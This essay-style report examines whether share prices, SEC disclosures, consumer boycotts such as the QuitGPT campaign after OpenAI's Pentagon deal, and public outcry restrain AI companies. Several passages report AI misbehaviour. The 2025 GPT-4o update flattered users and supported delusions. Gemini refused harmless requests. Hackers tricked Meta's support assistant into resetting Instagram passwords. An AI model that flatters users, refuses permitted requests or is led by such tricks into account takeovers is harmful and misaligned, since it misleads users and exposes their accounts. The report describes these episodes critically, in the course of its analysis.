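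The same difficulty affects the worst case that Muktadir-Al-Mukit cites. In 1984 toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and immediately killed more than 3,000 people. The company's shares fell 31.5%. Shareholders can therefore lose heavily when their company plainly causes great harm to outsiders, though much of that fall may have reflected the compensation that investors expected Union Carbide to pay.

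Some companies attract years of criticism with no visible effect. ExxonMobil faced heavy criticism through 2025 and early 2026 over its treatment of shareholders' climate proposals, yet its share price reached a record high in the first quarter of 2026. Oil companies' shares move for many reasons, so the criticism may still have lowered the share price, but not by enough to outweigh whatever was pushing it up.

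### Share prices after AI failures

Research on AI is newer, and there is less of it. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value, and recent failures reduced it more than older ones. Inaccurate results did the most damage, followed by safety failures, privacy breaches and then unfairness.

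That order is roughly what the theory predicts, because inaccuracy harms the paying customer, while unfairness often harms someone else, such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's software. The ranking does not prove the theory, since inaccuracy may be easier to demonstrate than unfairness, but it gives little reason to expect investors to penalize discrimination.

Song and colleagues also found that share prices fell further at small firms than at large ones. A large company has many other products, so one failed service threatens a smaller part of its profit. If the same is true of AI developers, the reputational constraint is weakest for the companies with the most users.

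Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found an average short-term loss of 21.04%, about 175 times the average seven-day loss in the ESG news data. But they had only five American companies in their sample, so one very large fall could account for most of the average. For example, four falls of 5% and one of 85.2% would give exactly 21.04%. Even if the falls were more alike, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 46% to a gain of about 4%.

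The five companies also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than firms without AI incidents. Durongkadej and colleagues present these as effects of the incidents, but the causation could partly run the other way, because a struggling bank may take less care when it installs new software. The researchers also found that the rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. Investors may have treated one bank's failure as a small warning about all of them.

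Investors can also mark a company down before it has done anything wrong. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) examined the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies with low ESG scores did 4 percentage points worse than companies with high scores, after the researchers adjusted for how much each company stood to gain from AI. The difference came from scores on social matters, particularly data privacy and security. Prices of options, which investors can use to insure against a fall, also suggested that investors were more worried about large losses.

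This is some of the best evidence that a good record has financial value before any harm occurs, as it must if reputation is to restrain companies in advance. But the evidence comes from a single event, ChatGPT's release, even though many share prices moved with it. The scores also measure how well a company manages social risk in general, so the result does not show that investors can tell a careful AI release from a careless one.

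### Why the averages may be less certain than they look

Research on cyberattacks gives a reason to doubt even the larger studies. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) examined incidents at 119 listed North American companies between 2012 and 2022. Share prices fell by an average of 0.89% over three days, similar to what earlier researchers had found. The odds of so large an average arising by chance were well under 1% by the usual calculation, but the result was no longer statistically significant after two corrections.

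One correction accounts for volatility. Share prices swing more widely around big news than in the calm months researchers use to estimate normal behaviour, so a fall that looks extraordinary compared with those months may be unremarkable in a turbulent week.

The other deals with companies whose shares move together. Suppose a researcher has *n* incidents, each with an abnormal return that varies with standard deviation *σ*, and the average correlation between them is *ρ*. The standard error of the average, which measures its uncertainty, is

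(*σ* / √*n*) × √(1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

With 100 incidents, a standard deviation of 4% and no correlation between incidents, the standard error is 0.4%. An average fall of 0.89% is then 2.2 standard errors from zero, and the conventional threshold for significance is about two. With a correlation of only 0.05, the 100 incidents contain much less independent information. The standard error rises to almost 1%, and the same fall is less than one standard error from zero.

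The corrections removed the evidence for a general penalty on any company that suffers a cyberattack, but Celeny and colleagues still found significant losses in particular groups. These averaged 1.3% after data breaches and 5.21% at health companies. Both results make sense, because a stolen medical record hurts the patient who trusted the company with it.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI incidents, because a few companies are responsible for so many of them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) traced 1,901 incidents to companies with American securities filings, and five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) accounted for 76% of them. These five companies' share prices often rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to any one incident.

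### Which AI harms companies tell investors about

Companies listed in the United States have to describe their material risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mainly the annual Form 10-K. According to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), recent 10-Ks from the 500 largest American companies contain an average of 13 pages about risk, and false or incomplete statements can lead to SEC enforcement, private lawsuits or even criminal charges. Companies therefore have a reason to mention any harm they expect to become expensive.

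Allmendinger and colleagues used this to test whether harm to other people becomes a financial risk for the company that caused it. They collected 9,001 AI incidents between January 2016 and September 2026 from three public databases, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. A language model sorted both into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security flaws, and it agreed closely with a human on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. They then checked whether a company's filings covered the relevant type of risk before and after each incident.

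Most of the 9,001 incidents dropped out because no company that files with the SEC was involved. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from both before and after:

| | Risk type disclosed before the incident | Risk type not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed by the next filing | 845 | 99 |
| Not disclosed in the next filing | 7 | 950 |

In half of the cases, the company never disclosed that type of risk. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned of harmful AI content in its filings both before and after Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024. But neither filing covered the kind of harm caused that month by changes to Google's search algorithms, which cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80% and threatened their income and the country's press freedom.

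Disclosure rates differed greatly by type of harm. Companies had disclosed the risk type by the next filing in 67% of cases involving system failures, in which an AI system makes an error, breaks down or comes under attack. They had disclosed it in 2% of cases involving harms to society, such as damage to public information, democracy or the distribution of power. Companies left out the risk type in 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organizations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society as a whole.

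Scams also fit the pattern. When criminals use AI to put fake celebrity endorsements on Facebook, the victims lose their savings, while American law largely shields the platform from liability for what other people post. Companies failed to disclose this type of risk in 42% of cases. Tesla, by contrast, had already disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, many of which involved crashes with its driver-assistance features switched on.

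The 2% figure depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. When they used seven broad categories instead of 24 narrow ones, the share of social harms that companies left out fell from 98% to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbots then counted as a warning about damage to public information. The share for system failures stayed at 33%, so companies still left out social harms more often, but by a smaller margin.

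Disclosure has improved quickly in some areas. Companies failed to disclose the risk type in 68% of incidents in 2022, but in only 26% in the first half of 2026. For discrimination and offensive content that affected whole groups, the share fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since. For harms to society, it fell only from 99% to 96%.

The timing of the improvement suggests that companies were responding far more to a general sense that AI was risky than to their own scandals. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a new type of AI risk. Only 6% came within a year of a similar incident at that company, and 94% came in 2023 or later, after ChatGPT's release.

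Incidents usually didn't change what companies told their investors either. Only 1% of the 1,901 incidents led to a revision that referred to the product, technology or harm involved, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. In April 2026, for example, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into resetting the passwords of Instagram accounts, including those of some prominent people. Meta's annual report in January had already warned of security flaws in its AI. After the break-ins, Meta reworded the warning but added nothing about that kind of attack. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) followed 307 incidents at 21 companies through a year of filings and found a disclosure specific to the incident in only 1.3% of cases.

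Vague warnings may protect a company's share price. Allmendinger and colleagues cite work by Jiang and colleagues (2026), who found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have already allowed for the danger, which is how disclosure should work. But almost half of the valid matches that Allmendinger and colleagues checked rested on general statements, such as Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed". If such statements also reduce the fall in share price, a company can limit its losses for much less than it would cost to fix the algorithm.

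This evidence shows what companies disclosed, but not what each incident cost them. A harm that never appears in a filing may have cost the company nothing, or the company may have failed to report the cost. Allmendinger and colleagues think the first explanation is more likely for harms to society, because people can sue or complain over discrimination and privacy, while damage to public debate rarely gives any one person a claim. Large companies may also leave out a risk because no single AI failure matters much to their investors, and such an omission can be legal. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72.

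The study also leaves out companies that do not file with the SEC, including OpenAI, Anthropic, TikTok and X. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. This gap is serious because a company that depends mainly on AI has more to lose from an AI scandal than Amazon does. The databases also rely on press reports, so they contain few incidents that journalists missed.

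### What companies do after an incident

A company that fears for its reputation can fix its product or dispute the story. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied press accounts of how companies and others responded to AI incidents. They started with 9,705 entries from the same three databases, using one article for each, and classified the responses in 6,893 of them. An existing list of safety measures did not cover all of these responses, so they added four categories: corrective or restrictive action, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and avoidance and denial. These four made up 37% to 42% of the labelled responses, depending on the database.

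A theory of crisis communication used to explain denial sorts a company's options into three groups: deny the problem or attack the accuser, make excuses that reduce its share of the blame, or apologize and compensate the victims. The more a company stands to lose from admitting a fault, the more it gains if a denial succeeds. But denial can protect the company's name while leaving the danger in place, and it delays the information that regulators, courts and the public need in order to act. Fear of reputational cost can therefore make people less safe.

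Popchanovska and colleagues recorded the responses that the press reported and did not verify that anyone carried them out. They counted a promise to retrain a model as a response whether or not the company retrained it, so their totals cannot show how often an incident led to restraint.

Evidence from other industries is a reason to be suspicious of the promises. Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues classified 21,932 press releases from before and after major violations, such as oil spills and large labour verdicts (*Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*). Companies did more to improve their image once a violation became public, but they aimed these efforts at consumers, whatever the offence, and the efforts typically did not help the people the companies had harmed.

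American mines are a better precedent. Allmendinger and colleagues mention that mine injuries fell after a law required operators to include safety records in their financial filings. Investors got this information because of a formal rule, but disclosing it evidently gave operators a reason to be more careful.

Their other example comes from AI itself. An independent audit publicly named companies whose face-analysis systems made more errors for some groups of people than for others. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, found that the companies later narrowed those gaps. Many of the people whose faces such systems misread are not the companies' customers, so publicity helped third parties here. The case may have been unusually favourable, because the companies could improve their software without giving up the product, and a more accurate system is also easier to sell. The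 audit had also measured the errors, so outsiders could repeat the test to see whether the software had changed.

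## The boycott of ChatGPT after OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the American military's classified networks. Over the next few days, angry users deleted ChatGPT from their phones. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares at the time, so an event study can't measure what the backlash cost it, but market research firms tracked downloads, deletions and daily use. Their figures are the best data on any consumer backlash against an AI company.

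### From Anthropic's refusal to OpenAI's amendment

The dispute began with Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude competes with ChatGPT. Anthropic already supplied the Pentagon, but its contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. The Pentagon now insisted that Anthropic allow "any lawful use". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on February 26. Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the law had not caught up with AI. Officials can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine those records into a picture of anyone's life. He also thought current AI was too unreliable to control weapons by itself.

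President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users accused OpenAI of opportunism because Altman had earlier backed Anthropic's position. OpenAI published extracts from the contract on February 28 and announced stricter wording on March 2. In a message to employees that day, Altman admitted that the rushed announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

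Before the Pentagon agreement, a campaign called QuitGPT was already urging people to leave ChatGPT. It began when public records revealed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump. Its organizers had counted about 17,000 pledges before the agreement, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. MediaPost noted that they also objected to American immigration authorities using a résumé-screening tool built on an OpenAI model. The agreement brought the campaign a far larger audience, but the earlier grievances make the boycott an imperfect test of whether customers punish companies for dangerous conduct, since some of the people who left were protesting against Trump.

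### How many people left

The most detailed figures come from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published these estimates for ChatGPT in the United States:

| | Saturday, February 28, against Friday | Sunday, March 1, against Saturday | Baseline or weekly comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| App uninstalls | +295% | not given | average daily change of +9% over the previous 30 days |
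| One-star reviews | +775% | +100% | not given |
| App downloads | −13% | −5% | average daily change of +2% over the previous 30 days |
| Daily app users | −13% | −5% | −2% on the week before |
| Website visits | −16% | not given | −17% on the week before |

A 295% rise means that almost four times as many Americans deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday, but the share who deleted it may still have been small. If one user in 2,000 had deleted it on Friday, about one in 500 would have done so on Saturday. The 9% baseline for daily growth is also odd. Uninstalls that grew by 9% every day would multiply thirteenfold in a month, so the daily numbers must normally fluctuate a good deal. Average daily uninstalls from February 28 to March 3 were three times the average for the previous 30 days, which is a more reliable comparison.

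One-star reviews rose from a tiny number. Lee put Monday's total at just over 5,000, 480% more than Sunday's. Working backwards gives about 860 on Sunday, 430 on Saturday and 50 on Friday. Saturday's 775% jump therefore amounted to fewer than 400 extra one-star reviews, for a product with more than 900 million weekly users.

Daily use matters more to OpenAI than reviews do, and it barely changed. Part of the weekend's fall was probably the usual weekend decline, since many people use chatbots for work or study. The 2% figure is a better guide, but it is unclear which day Lee compared with Monday, February 23. The comparison is fair if Lee used the following Monday, but if Lee used Sunday, the usual decline could account for the whole 2%, and the boycott's effect was even smaller.

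These numbers are all estimates. Muppidi reported in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* that Sensor Tower says it tracks 5 million consumers worldwide. Deleting the app also doesn't close the account, so its owner can still use ChatGPT in a web browser.

While ChatGPT struggled, Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, when it reached first place in Apple's US App Store. On March 2 it passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time. Its daily US users grew by a total of about 27% from Friday through Sunday. This growth was large for Claude but small relative to ChatGPT's user base. *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), from Apptopia, another app-tracking firm, put Claude at nearly 4% of daily users among the seven leading chatbot apps in the United States in February, and ChatGPT at 42%. Even if every new Claude user had given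 up ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 3% of its daily US users. Many probably kept both, since Fortune (2026) reported in early February that one in five AI users in Apptopia's data already had more than one app.

### How much of this the Pentagon agreement caused

The agreement almost certainly caused most of the spike in uninstalls. A normal weekend rise cannot explain it, because uninstalls reached three times the 30-day average, which includes several weekends. Americans had not lost interest in chatbots generally, since downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose 9% that Saturday while ChatGPT's fell 13%.

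Saturday's drop in ChatGPT downloads only took them back to about Thursday's level, because they had jumped 14% on Friday.

Claude's rise is harder to attribute to Anthropic's refusal. According to Lee, Claude was 124th in the App Store on January 28 and had been climbing for weeks. Quiroz-Gutierrez traced part of the climb to Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT. The ads in ChatGPT also gave users a reason to try something else. Apptopia attributed Claude's success largely to a better product and to advertising, and noted that the share of users abandoning Claude had fallen from 55% in August to 36% in February. However, those figures end almost exactly when the boycott began, so they are good evidence about the climb but not about what happened in March.

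ChatGPT was losing market share long before the boycott. Its share of daily users among the seven apps fell from 57% to 42% in the United States between August 2025 and February 2026, and its number of daily users there had dropped four months in a row. Gemini's share roughly doubled over the same period, helped by Google's ability to build it into Android phones and its search engine. The boycott had 17,000 pledges before the end of February, too few to have caused these changes.

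### The months that followed

By spring the anger had partly faded. The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* reported Sensor Tower estimates that uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April. Some of that increase reflects ChatGPT's growth. The app had 78% more monthly users in April than a year before, so uninstalls would have risen 78% even if each user had been no likelier to leave. If the figures cover the same users, each one was about 30% likelier to delete the app than a year earlier. The same adjustment for March gives a rate roughly two to three times the previous year's, depending on how much the user base had grown over the year.

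Growth was slowing too. In January, monthly users had been up 168% from a year earlier. The boycott may have contributed to the slowdown, but so did competition, and a product approaching a billion users cannot keep more than doubling every year. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed internal targets for new users and revenue, according to Particle.news' *ChatGPT Growth Slows as Uninstalls Surge, Raising Pressure on OpenAI*. No evidence links the missed targets specifically to the Pentagon agreement.

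In May, ChatGPT became the fastest mobile app to reach one billion monthly users, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). Its share of AI assistant users across apps and the web had fallen below 50% for the first time in March, and Claude's share in the United States had more than tripled. *ChatGPT's market share slips below 50% for first time* (2026) interpreted the spike in uninstalls as a sign that users care about trust and values as well as features. That is surely true of the users who left. The market shares are much weaker evidence for it, because Gemini held 27.7% of the market by May and owed much of that to Google's other products, according to TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (2026).

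Later figures show no lasting decline. ChatGPT passed one billion weekly users in August and had 1.2 billion by November, up from a little over 900 million in late February, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026). Claude also kept growing, and in October it received 14.8% of American visits to chatbot websites, close behind Gemini's 16.5%. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reported that the number of times people used ChatGPT was largely flat from July 2025, seven months before the boycott, to June 2026, four months after it, and then rose to a record in September.

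That September, Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of the industry, called for a boycott of all generative AI. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* argued that the leading companies were knowingly doing something dangerous and irreversible without the public's consent. The appeal was about safety, without party politics, and ChatGPT had its busiest month on record.

How long customers stay away matters as much as how many leave, because *L* in the deterrence condition is a share of all future profit. The hypothetical AI company with $200 billion of future profit earns about $10 billion a year if its profit is level and the interest rate is 5%. Losing 2% of that profit costs $0.2 billion if the loss lasts a year and $4 billion if it is permanent. ChatGPT's loss of daily users looks much more temporary than permanent. A 2% fall in users also need not mean a 2% fall in profit, since most users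 pay nothing and cost money to serve.

### What the campaign's millions counted

QuitGPT's own totals were far larger than any figure in the app data, but they counted something different. In early March the campaign claimed that 1.5 million people had "taken action", which could mean cancelling a subscription, sharing a boycott message or signing up on the website, as Farrant explained in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*. The total soon passed 2.5 million, and FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* gave a similar definition.

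Later accounts tended to omit the qualifications attached to the numbers. A MediaPost columnist wrote of being "one of the 1.5 million who canceled". The OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, stated that the campaign had "mobilized" 1.5 million people.

The organizers gave a much lower figure for cancellations. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech industry whistleblowers, they claimed 4.5 million supporters but estimated that they had directly caused a little over 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org had not verified either number. If both are right, fewer than one supporter in 20 cancelled because of the campaign. Even so, losing 200,000 paying customers is a real loss, and more meaningful than several million shared posts.

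### What OpenAI changed in the contract

The original contract let the Pentagon use OpenAI's systems for "all lawful purposes". Its surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". Axios pointed out that this wording could have allowed the Pentagon to analyze location records, browsing histories and financial details bought from data brokers. Amodei had described the same gap in the law two days before OpenAI published its terms.

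The new wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. As written, this is a substantial improvement. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted in TechRadar, said the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered" and that the update addressed them.

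The force of the agreement's surveillance clause is hard to judge. It covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so the Pentagon might argue that it doesn't apply to information about Americans gathered during some other task. The clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a court could read as allowing whatever the law allows. According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's muddled explanations that week only raised more questions about how far it would go to satisfy the government.

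The published amendment did not change the weapons clause, which bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI relied instead on running the models only in the cloud, because a fully autonomous weapon would need the software on board, and on having OpenAI engineers monitor how the military used the models. It also maintained that the contract tied the limits to current laws and policies, so a later government could not loosen the limits by rewriting those laws and policies.

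OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but it would have to notice the breach and be willing to give up the customer. Nobody else can enforce the agreement, because OpenAI released only extracts of it and the work takes place on classified networks. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, warned of "layers of opacity" that would make the effects of military AI very hard to study. Brown welcomed the new language but did not think the world should have to trust AI companies or intelligence agencies with its safety.

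One Pentagon official told Axios that the added wording proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The official had reason to play down a concession, but the remark suggests the Pentagon did not think it was giving up much.

OpenAI's amendment therefore counts as limited restraint. The company altered a risky deployment within three days, before anyone had reported harm from it, but did not delay or abandon it. Customers deserve only part of the credit. The Decoder linked the change to criticism from OpenAI's employees as well as to cancellations, and Altman first explained it in a message to staff. Rewriting a few sentences may also have been easy enough that a modest threat sufficed.

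### Whether people will pay for safer AI

Surveys suggest that many people distrust AI. Half of Americans are more concerned than excited about it, according to Pew figures quoted by Axios, and TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) noted that ChatGPT passed that mark as public feeling about AI was getting worse. But an experiment can measure what people would give up for a safer product better than an opinion poll can.

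For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026, three months after the boycott. Each person chose six times between two hypothetical subscription plans, with the option to reject both. The plans varied at random in price and in how the company treated users' conversations. In such an experiment, a feature is worth $5 a month if people choose a plan with it as often as an otherwise identical plan that lacks it and costs $5 less.

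A guarantee that no human would read their conversations was worth $11.20 a month to people, compared with $6.46 for freedom from sponsored answers and $2.97 for a promise not to train AI on their conversations. The value of the guarantee against human readers rose from $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. Price was still the most common main reason for a choice, at 38%.

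Those sums are sizable, but nobody had to pay them. More than 80% of the same people were concerned about how companies used their data, yet only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou also left the rejections out of the dollar estimates, so the estimates cover only people who would buy some plan, not those whose distrust would keep them from buying any.

Every feature in the experiment protected the user. Zou did not ask what people would pay for a developer that refuses to help with surveillance or tests its models for dangerous abilities, so the experiment did not measure how much customers value the safety of strangers. The boycott is better evidence of this. The Pentagon agreement did not make ChatGPT any worse at answering questions, but some people left because of what the agreement might do to others.

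Trust in AI seems to affect whether people pay for it at all. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI systems that carry out tasks for them. Each additional unit of trust in AI was associated with 1.52 times the odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 60%. Among those willing to pay something, trust had no significant relation to the amount. If distrust causes this pattern, a disgraced company would lose some subscribers but could charge the rest as much as before. However, the data are correlational, and people who like AI may be more likely both to trust it and to pay for it.

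### Why distrust seldom makes people switch

Someone who distrusts every AI company equally has no reason to switch assistants. Zou found that users of the leading assistants trusted AI in general at similar rates, between 35% and 37%.

A company with a good claim to being careful may still struggle to convince people who don't use its product. Among people who knew of Claude but did not use it, 41% put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. For ChatGPT, the figure among people who knew of it but did not use it was 54%. These figures date from three months after Anthropic made headlines around the world by refusing the Pentagon. Zou concluded that people come to trust Claude mainly by using it, but people who already trusted Claude may also have been more likely to try it.

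Ignorance plays a part, since about 60% of the users surveyed did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Knowing the answer predicted protective steps, such as deleting one's history, better than an extra point of concern on a five-point scale did. This fits the earlier argument that *d* depends on what customers learn, and it means campaigners could help by informing users.

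Switching assistants also takes effort. German drivers who were angry about the Brent Spar could use the next filling station, but an assistant that has stored months of conversations, files and preferences is harder to replace. Four in five of Zou's respondents had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% regularly gave different tasks to different ones. Anthropic had recently released a tool that let people bring their stored memories to Claude, which Lee thought might have helped it win subscribers. If switching became as easy as changing filling stations, a careless developer would risk losing more customers.

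Finally, each user bears the full inconvenience of leaving, but one departure makes no visible difference to a company with hundreds of millions of users. Someone can sincerely disapprove of OpenAI and still reasonably decide that cancelling would achieve nothing. This reasoning does not apply to large customers. The QuitGPT organizers described a campaigner at the University of Edinburgh who had gathered 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth more than a million dollars a year. OpenAI would notice losing that contract far more than losing 500 individual users.

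## AI products changed or withdrawn after a public outcry

Consumer products are easier to judge than OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, most of which stayed secret, because any user can check whether a feature is gone.

This section compares six episodes. In 2023 the technology news site CNET published AI-written articles that contained factual errors. In 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini drew historically inaccurate pictures of people, and Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds so that users can search for things they saw earlier. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that caused it to flatter users. That August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and users demanded the old model back. The sixth is Meta's tagging feature in Muse Image.

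Where complaints began almost at once, the table counts days from the launch or announcement.

| Episode | What the company did | Time to the change | Before or after harm? | Known cost | How long it lasted | Legal pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNET's AI articles, January 2023 | Paused them and issued corrections | Within weeks | After | Not published | About a month | None reported |
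| Gemini's images of people, February 2024 | Switched them off | A few days after the outcry, three weeks after launch | After | Not published | Months | An Indian minister raised possible breaches of the law |
| Recall, May to June 2024 | Turned it off by default, added encryption, delayed release | 18 days to the redesign, 24 to the delay | Before | A late release | Delay of ten months | British and Irish privacy regulators were asking questions |
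| Flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Restored the previous version | 2 days to the first fix, 3 to the rollback | After | Not published | Later models flattered less | None reported |
| GPT-4o's removal, August 2025 | Gave it back to paying users | 1 to 3 days | The change itself added a risk | Some cancellations | Six months | None reported |
| Muse Image tagging, July 2026 | Withdrew it | 3 days | After | Not published | Open-ended | None reported |

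### Quick reversals and slow repairs

In all six episodes the company changed its conduct as well as its wording, usually within days. The companies could move so fast partly because they only had to undo something. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable for the flattering update. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25, gave the model new instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and on Monday began a return to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

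OpenAI took much longer to fix a problem that it could not solve by restoring an earlier version. ChatGPT sometimes responded badly to people in mental distress, and OpenAI had already mentioned mental health and emotional over-reliance as dangers in its May 2 account of the flattery. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update five months later, on October 3, which drew on advice from more than 170 mental health experts and cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because teaching a model to recognize distress is harder than switching back to an old one. The short delays in the table, however, come from the easy cases. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot reverse the release, even after a public outcry.

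A company can also reverse a quick change just as quickly. CNET eventually corrected more than half of its AI-written stories, and in January 2023 it told staff that it would stop using AI to write them. By February, according to press accounts reviewed by Popchanovska and colleagues, it was preparing to use the AI tool again.

Regulators sometimes act just as quickly. In 2023 a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details. Italy's data protection authority immediately restricted OpenAI's use of Italians' data and gave the company 20 days to report how it had addressed the problem. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it that spring after fixing several violations. The authority could act at once because it was enforcing an existing law.

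### Why only Microsoft acted before release

The flattering update went into a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model even supported delusions and destructive ideas.

Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it and later admitted this was "the wrong call". Fear of an outcry could hardly have prevented the release, because the managers did not think they had anything to hide.

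Google also paused Gemini's generation of images of people in 2024. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those with a particular historical setting. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned, and Google restored it later that year.

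Microsoft changed Recall before any customer had it. It unveiled the feature on May 20, 2024, four weeks before the planned release. Recall stored pictures of the user's screen on the user's own computer, and Microsoft argued that an attacker would need both the machine and the owner's login. *Privacy regulators quiz Microsoft over Windows' incoming Recall AI feature* (Meyer, 2024) set out the objections. The pictures could include passwords and bank account numbers, and people often share a computer and its login with their families. The security expert Eva Galperin pointed out that this could put victims of domestic abuse at risk. Recall would also be on by default.

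On June 7, 2024, Microsoft changed Recall from on by default to opt-in, as SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft makes Windows' Recall feature opt-in following cybersecurity concerns* (2024) reported. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) also says that Recall's screenshots would stay encrypted until users proved they were at the computer. On June 13 Microsoft postponed the general release and promised volunteer testers a version "in the coming weeks".

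Testers got Microsoft's Recall feature in December 2024, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Rolls Recall Feature Out to General Public After Privacy Backlash*. Other owners of suitable PCs got it on April 25, 2025, the date of Microsoft's *Responsible AI and trustworthy innovation on Windows* (2025), but people in the European Economic Area had to wait longer.

Microsoft credited customer feedback for the redesign, but legal pressure probably contributed. The British and Irish privacy regulators had contacted the company by May 22. As Meyer noted, European regulators have generally held that failing to switch something off does not count as consent, and Microsoft's first change addressed that problem. The long delay after June also suggests that the software was not ready, in which case Microsoft might have had to postpone it anyway.

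Even so, announcing Recall early gave critics four weeks to find its faults. OpenAI expected its April update to be subtle and did not announce it beforehand, so nobody outside the company could object until people were already using it. People were still angry about Microsoft's AI features after the redesign. Windows Central's *You won* later reported that the company was considering rethinking Recall again and reducing the number of buttons for Copilot, its AI assistant. Having too many buttons is more a nuisance than a danger, but it affects something every Windows user can see.

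### Failures that fit in a screenshot

People didn't need an expert to see that Gemini's historical images were absurd, and public figures in several countries criticised them. Eastern Mirror (2024) reported that Elon Musk had accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming" and that an Indian minister was concerned about possible breaches of the country's IT laws. Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation* reported that Google disabled images of people on February 22. Raghavan conceded that the feature had "missed the mark", and Meta used the same phrase about Muse Image two years later. The pictures offended many people but were unlikely to endanger anyone.

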